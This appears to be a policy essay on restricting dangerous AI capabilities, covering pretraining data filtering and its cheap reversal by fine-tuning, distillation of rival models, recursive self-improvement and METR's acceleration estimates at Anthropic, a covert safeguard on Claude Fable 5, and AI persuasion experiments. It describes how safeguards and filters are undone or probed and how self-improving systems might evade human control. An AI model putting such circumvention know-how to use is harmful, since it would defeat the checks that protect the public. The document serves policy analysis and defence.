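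Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system then in use, but the December findings affect cryptography in current use. The companies said these findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

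The restriction should reduce revenue very little, because few customers pay an AI company to break the encryption everyone relies on. It could do more harm to cryptographers. As the companies pointed out, people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, and a filter that blocks new attacks may block the researchers making those attempts. The promised safeguards also cover the companies' internal models, so their own staff may lose access to some of these skills too, whereas with Fable and Mythos, Anthropic had withheld skills only from customers.

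The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The concern is serious, but publishing the methods now would help attackers before most organisations could protect themselves. Secrecy will become less important as organisations move to newer encryption standards, which do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other laboratories may find the same weaknesses before everyone else has moved.

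## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether

Fable's filters leave the dangerous skills inside the model, so anyone who steals its parameters or gets past the filters has them. A developer can avoid this by never teaching the model those skills, which usually means removing the relevant documents from the text it learns from. Customers who never ask about the topic should notice no difference, and nobody has to monitor what they ask.

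### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, gives the fullest public account. The researchers had to search about 410 million web documents for biology that might help someone build a weapon. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers on the topic and picked out terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, such as "filoviruses". After a second check, the blocklist contained 6,178 terms.

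The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. This was about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a short final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second classifier checked the flagged documents and removed only about 5% of the total. The second check is useful because the blocklist flags many irrelevant documents. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

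The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same amount of text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed. They tested what the models had learned with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could guess. They also ran a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

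| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice (chance is 25%) | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, answers rated separately (chance is 25%) | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

General ability barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering makes models better. These models were less capable than other open models of their size, and nobody had trained them to chat or act as agents. The tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a paying customer would notice the filter.

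Anthropic ran a similar experiment, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of scoring documents. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the training text, so the filter used a much smaller model. Filtering reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, this removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The same calculation gives 42% for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* on multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's filter gave modest protection, but scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

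### Newer methods

Removing whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text, because an article about growing vegetables indoors might be removed for a single mention of *E. coli*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to acquire dangerous knowledge, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was only 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, and about the same as one in other subjects.

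A developer that filters its training data must train a second model to serve vetted customers who need the missing knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper method. They add small modules to the model and train it so that, for example, most of what it learns from virology papers ends up in a virology module. With that module switched off, the model behaves much like one trained on filtered data. They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. One training run replaced five, and the method continued to work in models with up to 5 billion parameters. If it also works at commercial scale, a developer could sell the full model to vetted laboratories and a version without the module to everyone else.

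### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge after training, so developers can apply it to models they already have. The 2024 paper that introduced WMDP also proposed an unlearning method, which scrambles a model's internal representations of text on the unwanted topic and is designed to leave the rest intact. This kind of removal has not proved durable, since even the most tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

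Filtering lasts longer than unlearning, probably because it leaves less hidden knowledge to recover. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning. They also mention that training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs can make unlearning last, but this requires a second training run, which gives up much of the saving.

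### Facts and skills

A model can use facts it never learned if somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. Models trained on filtered data did well. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model.

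The researchers point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool could use that tool without the model. This is reassuring if the danger lies in single facts, but less so if a capable agent can read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together. The weakness could also be commercially useful, because a developer could sell one filtered model to everyone and connect only trusted customers to a database of sensitive research. That would restore much of the lost value without retraining.

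Filtering is also less effective if the model can infer the missing skill from the rest of its training. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a chess model without teaching it how to respond to check. It still gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. But the legal reply it rated most likely was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance.

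When Marosi and Antal gave chess models the missing training data, the models needed less than 1% of the data a new model would have needed, or 3% to 8% including the steps required to restart training. This share fell as the models improved. A model with 7 billion parameters regained the ability to program in Rust in much the same way. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better on larger models. Filtering leaves a larger model further below the ability it would otherwise have had, but that model has also learned more related material and can catch up quickly.

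O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Much of what a weapon-builder needs from biology, chemistry or nuclear physics is knowledge of this kind, although planning experiments and fixing failed ones also take skill. Hacking depends much less on such knowledge. A developer could filter out descriptions of known attacks, but Mythos learned to find new software flaws from general training in coding and reasoning.

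The other dangerous capabilities consist almost entirely of ordinary skills, such as coding, mathematics and fluent conversation, and open-ended agency has no subject matter to remove. A developer could leave papers on how to train models out of the training data, but an agent with internet access could read them later. Leaving out code would make the model safer in several ways, but it would eliminate the industry's coding products. Filtering is therefore suitable only for the weapons half of one of the five capabilities.

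### The loss to biology and medicine

Removing even weapons-relevant knowledge from a model makes it less useful to some legitimate customers. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly damages ordinary chemistry and biology. Mistakes are also hardest to correct in these subjects. Anthropic could remove most of Fable's biology fallbacks by retraining a classifier, but a model that had never learned the biology would have needed further training.

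Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, show more clearly who loses from filtering. They trained specialised protein models with and without viral proteins in the training data. Performance on other proteins hardly changed, so a company designing enzymes could use the filtered model as before. But their broadest filters exclude all viruses, including the adeno-associated viruses used in gene therapy.

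Filtering also damaged predictions about viruses unevenly. In the largest model, it clearly worsened predictions about mutations only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the influenza family barely changed. Filtering would therefore deprive HIV researchers of a useful tool while doing very little to hinder someone trying to alter influenza.

For general-purpose models, the tests are mostly exam questions, and nobody has measured what a drug company would pay for the missing expertise. The filtered topic and closely related ones probably account for a small share of revenue at a company that sells mainly coding agents, but they could account for most of it at a company that sells only biology models.

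### Models that anyone can download

Companies such as Anthropic can combine filtering with safety classifiers and trusted access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers of open-weight models cannot rely on classifiers or trusted access after release, because users run the model on their own computers and can alter it. The developer also cannot recall the model. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so any capability that Anthropic withholds may be available in a free open-weight model the following year.

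Some developers of biology models already filter their data. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, an open model of genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The training data for ESM3-open also excluded a large set of viral proteins.

The computing needed to undo these filters is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest protein model with $47 to $79 of computing. They also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, even though it withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The right data may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But an attacker would not have this problem with viruses whose protein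 sequences are in public databases.

Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and then used some of them to make the model worse at medicine, with one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text (about 16 novels) to undo this, compared with 0.10 million (less than one novel) after filtering alone. The method also raised the model's error on biology questions by about a third more than filtering alone did. The attacker still needed only a small amount of text, though an unfiltered model of that size would not have known much medicine anyway.

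Filters are easy to undo, which also limits the commercial loss, because a legitimate laboratory can use its own data to restore the knowledge it needs. Filtering mainly stops people who lack the data or expertise to retrain a model, and Amazon's weapons threshold concerns non-experts. But a single skilled person could remove that protection by restoring the knowledge and publishing the altered model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models included no tests of how well the models withstand tampering.

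### Copying a skill through its answers

Developers can also copy the skills of a rival's model without its training data or parameters through distillation, which means training their own model on a huge number of its answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The three US agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used intermediaries to evade regional restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

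China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the same month, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The US agencies also call the technique legitimate and useful, but they object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms.

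Distillation threatens restrictions on skills more than restrictions on facts. If a model never learned a piece of weapons-relevant biology, its answers are unlikely to contain it, and a safety classifier can withhold many of the answers that do. But developers sell coding and reasoning to everyone, so a rival can copy those skills from ordinary answers and may get much of the hacking skill with them. Trying to prevent this can lose sales, because a company that sends millions of requests may be a rival copying the model or one of the developer's best customers, and any safeguard that tries to tell them apart will sometimes block the customer.

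## Automated AI research, the capability both most feared and most wanted

The coding and reasoning abilities that developers sell to everyone are also most of what an AI system needs to do AI research. Forethought fears automated AI research most, and laboratories want it, because it could speed itself up. A better model helps build its successor sooner, and that successor helps even more with the next one.

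### When the loop speeds up

Such a loop does not have to accelerate. Better AI does more research each month, but researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the amount it needs to do:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × (growth in research needed / growth in research done per month)

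Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its AI software in 12 months, and can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next takes nine months (12 × 1.5/2) and the one after that takes less than seven. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the next takes 15 months and the one after that almost 19, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

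Taken literally, the faster case would fit infinitely many doublings into four years, so something else must eventually hold it back. The most likely limit is computing power for experiments. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think a runaway loop on a fixed stock of computers would be about as likely as not if it needed only researchers' effort. But researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. The computing used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that progress depends on experiments, although two matching growth rates can't show how strongly.

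The strength of that dependence is measured by σ, the elasticity of substitution that economists use for weak links in an economy. Erdil and Barnett mention an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, they expect the loop to die out before software becomes ten times as efficient. The formula for weak links gives a similar result. If research is half thinking and half experiments, unlimited thinking multiplies research output by (1/0.5)^(0.7/0.3), or about five. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and if it is 1 or more, there is no such ceiling. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is poor, but they treat a runaway as unlikely by default.

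### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

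The published part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

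The case that progress is accelerating also depends heavily on models that outsiders have never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training computation, although factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

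Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, and it also indicates that Anthropic thinks the information would be valuable to a rival.

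Under Anthropic's safety policy, it matters whether the pace of research progress has slightly less or slightly more than doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

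METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

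In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

Anthropic has published a far more striking number about its engineers. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what the figure could imply under different assumptions about how easily code replaces other research work:

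- If code is a poor replacement, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster. Researchers would then spend about a third as long on code as they used to, and the time they saved would make them about 2.75 times as productive overall.
- If code is a very good replacement, each hour of coding produces only 4.2 times as much as before, and researchers reached the eightfold figure by nearly doubling the hours they spend on it.

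A gain in research productivity, in turn, produces a smaller gain in model progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that AI assistance does not directly give a company more chips or data, and that research has steep diminishing returns, so AI must speed up research by far more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Anthropic's figures at least decline in the expected order, from eight times the code to perhaps 2.75 times the research productivity and about twice the progress, although they cover different periods.

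Google DeepMind also credits AI with some of its recent progress. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than a loop with little or no human involvement. His remark is also much weaker evidence than METR's assessment of Anthropic, because it does not indicate how large the effect is.

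Doubling the speed of research at Anthropic doesn't prove that acceleration will become self-sustaining, because one generation of good coding agents could double the speed once and later generations could add little. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's computing power also grew during the period, so we can't tell from its record what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. If he is right, laboratories may learn whether the acceleration sustains itself before legislators agree on how to define automated AI research.

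### What automated research could earn

Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work, and that automating research is very unlikely to be worth more than anything else AI could do. The opposite is easy to assume because research produces new technology, and the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all emphasised AI's benefits to science.

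The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett double this to 0.4 to include publicly funded research. Output per hour of labour grew by about 1.9% a year over the same period, so research spending accounted for roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

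Automating research also has a smaller potential market than automating other work. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so most of the wages that AI could replace are outside research. A company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit, because its competitors and customers gain from its discoveries too.

Erdil and Barnett add that research will be harder to automate than people expect. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one could be done that way. The others required work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They expect that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

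Their argument fits current sales. Companies pay for agents to write payroll software and answer customers, and few of them want to train a frontier model. The most eager buyers of automated AI research are AI developers, who are a tiny part of the economy, so refusing to sell it to them would cost very little.

Critics reply that AI research may be unusually easy to automate, because researchers do it on computers, get results quickly and can tolerate many bad ideas if a few are brilliant. Salaries in the field are so high that replacing even one researcher would save a lot of money, and AI companies have years of internal records on which to train a replacement. They might therefore automate their own research before payroll and similar work, even if that work is worth more in total. Critics also argue that the historical share is an uncertain guide to a technology that can do the research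 itself, and that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than productivity statistics would show.

METR's findings support the critics on timing. Erdil and Barnett argued against a runaway by noting that AI coding tools had not dramatically accelerated research, but their use of GPT-4.5 to sort research tasks suggests they wrote before the best coding agents were available. Their commercial argument still looks strong, since ordinary software work has brought in most of the visible revenue growth, though AI research is becoming more important to the developers themselves. Erdil and Barnett also accept that an AI that could automate all research, but nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

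### Value in a race

Sales of automated AI research would not measure all of its value, because a laboratory can also use it to improve its own models. Suppose two laboratories start level, and one begins to improve its models twice as fast as the other. After a year, the faster laboratory is ahead by a year of the slower one's progress. It can then sell a much better product and use its better model for the next year's research.

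Investors seem to be paying for this prospect already. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* quotes Jasjeet Sekhon, the company's chief strategy officer, calling recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on computing. If so, a ban could reduce the value of AI companies by far more than it reduced their sales. But much of that value is an advantage over rivals, which the companies cannot all have at once. An effective ban on every laboratory would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, while a ban on only one would give the others an advantage.

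### A limit on training

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's note on selective limits, would let only an international project train certain models. The restriction would cover only very large training runs aimed at automating machine-learning research or chip design, or at another potentially catastrophic technology, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train equally large models for other purposes and keep the profits.

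MacAskill argues that without automated research, AI would move more slowly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that might be very hard to control. He also hopes the narrow scope would win support. Companies could still do cutting-edge research and perhaps buy shares in the project. Other countries would get advanced AI for most purposes, so they would have less reason to build a rival industry and more to lose by disrupting the arrangement.

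The weak point is the word "aimed". Mythos became good at hacking even though Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and a model trained to write excellent software may become good at AI research in the same way. A rule about a developer's purpose would permit that model, while a rule about what the model can do might forbid it, along with the coding products that seem to bring in much of the industry's revenue. MacAskill's claim that companies "could still make major profits" without the capability depends on whether they can build a model that is good at writing most software but bad at AI research, which nobody appears to have done at commercial scale.

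Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the work of an AI laboratory into more than sixty tasks. Some, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, are specific to AI research. Others, such as keeping large computing clusters running and keeping a service stable for customers, require skills similar to those a bank or a streaming company needs. Restricting AI research by removing these skills from a model would make it a worse product for people who have nothing to do with AI research.

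The proposal also comes late if METR is right. A limit on new training runs would not restrict models that already speed up research, and a laboratory could use those models to run many experiments too small to reach the threshold. The limit could still slow the loop by preventing the next model from being a much better researcher. But a government would need to regulate what happens inside laboratories to stop them from using the models they already have.

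A law could limit automated AI research using Epoch AI's ratings, which run from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. The law could allow laboratories to reach 4 on every task but require them to stay below 5 on a few, such as choosing which model to train next. Customers would lose nothing, because models could still have the skill and the law would restrict only how laboratories use it. However, Epoch AI's researchers warn that their ratings are subjective and that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble how people do research now.

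### Fable 5's limit on AI development

Anthropic tried a much narrower restriction when it released Fable 5 in June. Besides the filters on hacking and biology, it added a safeguard against requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers whose precautions might be weaker than its own. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but it thought some developers would ignore that rule.

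Unlike the other filters, this one did not notify the customer. Fable kept answering, but Anthropic made it less effective by altering the customer's prompt, changing the model's internal activity while it worked, or adjusting a small number of its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It disclosed the safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page document about safety, but left it out of the launch announcement.

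AI researchers were furious within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the hidden restriction "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Requests that triggered it would go to Opus 4.8, as restricted security and biology requests already did, and customers would see a notice every time.

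Making the filter visible made it less precise. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. This makes technical sense because some automated attacks send a filter thousands of slightly different requests and learn from which ones it blocks. An attacker learns much less if the only sign of a block is a slightly worse answer. Anthropic warned that customers might see more false positives while it refined the new version. One researcher reported that Fable had already handed off to Opus 4.8 a request to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, although the answer was still good.

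A hidden safeguard causes problems beyond the 0.03% of traffic it affects. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) argues that users cannot report a false positive they never see, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier filters. Any researcher who got a disappointing answer would also have to wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it. Far more people could therefore lose trust in the product than the safeguard affects.

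The same post raises a problem that making the filter visible would not solve. Safety research often looks like the work Anthropic wanted to restrict. People who study how training makes a model safer, or what happens inside it, build and alter language models with the same tools as developers who want to make them more capable. The post's author asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Almost none of them could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable at all. The restriction could therefore slow some safety research. Trusted access for safety researchers would help, but someone would have to decide whose research qualifies.

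Other critics objected that Anthropic had shut out rivals while keeping the full capability for itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that the leading laboratory would keep advancing while everyone else fell further behind. This objection is persuasive for smaller developers and universities, which depend on models they can buy, but less so for OpenAI and Google, which have strong models of their own. The safeguard was therefore unlikely to slow the developers closest to Anthropic, and it did not slow Anthropic's own research.

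The safeguard probably cost Anthropic very little revenue. If 0.03% of traffic brought in the same share of Anthropic's $81 billion in annualised revenue, the affected business would be worth about $24 million. Even if those requests were ten times as valuable as average, it would be worth about $240 million, or 0.3% of revenue, and Opus would preserve some of it. The visible version may affect more traffic, but most of what Anthropic meant to block was help for competitors, which its terms already prohibited, so it would probably lose little business that it wanted.

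### Limits on the laboratories themselves

By September 2026, some politicians and campaigners wanted limits on work inside the laboratories. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that can act without human direction to change their main goals or the controls used to contain them or shut them down. Developers could resume such work only once the government had set safeguards and a new agency had approved it. The agency would license the training and release of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties.

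The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked for faster but less specific action. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement from the same month, Brakel (2026) urged countries to press companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement until researchers had found out how to make it safe. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made the same request. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

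Khanna's ban would last until an agency was ready to approve the activity, and Brakel's limit would last until research had made it safe. The effect of either on a laboratory would depend heavily on what counts as recursive self-improvement. If the term covers any use of AI to build better AI, as it seems to in Kavukcuoglu's account, then Anthropic and DeepMind are already doing it, and their engineers would have to give up coding agents that every other software company can buy. If it covers only a loop with no people in it, a laboratory could comply by keeping a few employees to approve what the AI proposes, and its research might still go almost as fast.

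In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on security policy, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is promising because the same model can be harmless or alarming depending on how a laboratory uses it. It is routine for an agent to fix bugs in training software for an engineer, but not for thousands of copies of the same model to choose experiments, run them and train their own replacement. Inspectors could check, for example, who starts large training runs, who can change the goals of the next model, and how much computing AI can use without a person's approval.

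METR's figures give a rough estimate of how much a strict internal ban would slow a laboratory. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. A year's progress at the current rate would then take 20 months. A laboratory that accepted the ban alone would fall about five months behind an equally fast rival in the first year, and further behind if the loop is accelerating. These numbers are as uncertain as METR's estimates, but even half the delay would be serious in an industry where leading companies release new models every few months.

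Customers, by contrast, could keep using current models for everything they do now under the ban, and would lose only the chance to get better models sooner. If every leading laboratory slowed down together, few customers could switch to a better model, so most of the lost revenue would come from delay. The loss could still be large, because AI sales grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026 and better models probably drove much of that growth. The delay would also postpone any medical or scientific advances that depend on better models.

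Limiting the computing used for experiments might cause less disruption than banning AI assistance. If such computing is as important as Erdil and Barnett think, a cap would slow the loop without restricting which tools engineers may use. Customers' requests could run on separate computers outside the cap. The cap would work badly if laboratories found ways to learn much more from small experiments, and inspectors would need a way to tell research computing from computing that serves customers. Verification hardware might help with this, but Brakel is still asking governments to invest in developing it.

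Many people inside the laboratories want some means of slowing down. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement called *Pacing the frontier*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced the text, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They did not promise to stop using AI in their own research, and doing so would have put them behind anyone who refused. The statement is evidence that at least some of the people with the most strategic value to lose would accept a limit if it also applied to their rivals.

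Such a limit would have to reach beyond the United States. Khanna's bill asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements and to use targeted export controls to deter China and other adversaries from building dangerous AI. Without such agreements or controls, an American limit could slow the leading laboratories until a foreign one overtook them. Foreign developers would not need access to Fable, since they can run open-weight models on their own computers. Anthropic could, on its own and within days, refuse to sell research automation. But for laboratories to stop using it internally, governments would have to persuade each one that its competitors had stopped too.

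## Persuasion that sells and persuasion that manipulates

A ban on automated AI research would mainly deprive laboratories of an advantage over their rivals, but limits on persuasion could directly reduce sales. A chatbot that can talk a voter into opposing a new railway can probably talk a shopper into buying a more expensive laptop, and whatever makes a lonely teenager unwilling to stop chatting may also make subscribers renew. Persuasion is also harder to filter than hacking or virology, because it has no subject matter of its own and often looks like a good explanation.

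### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

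Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Later training by the developer made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average.

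The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A group with modest computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access from any leading developer.

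More persuasive models were often less accurate. The newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to argue from information. But the errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Making many claims quickly seems both to change minds and to produce mistakes, so a developer might be able to reduce the mistakes without losing much persuasive power.

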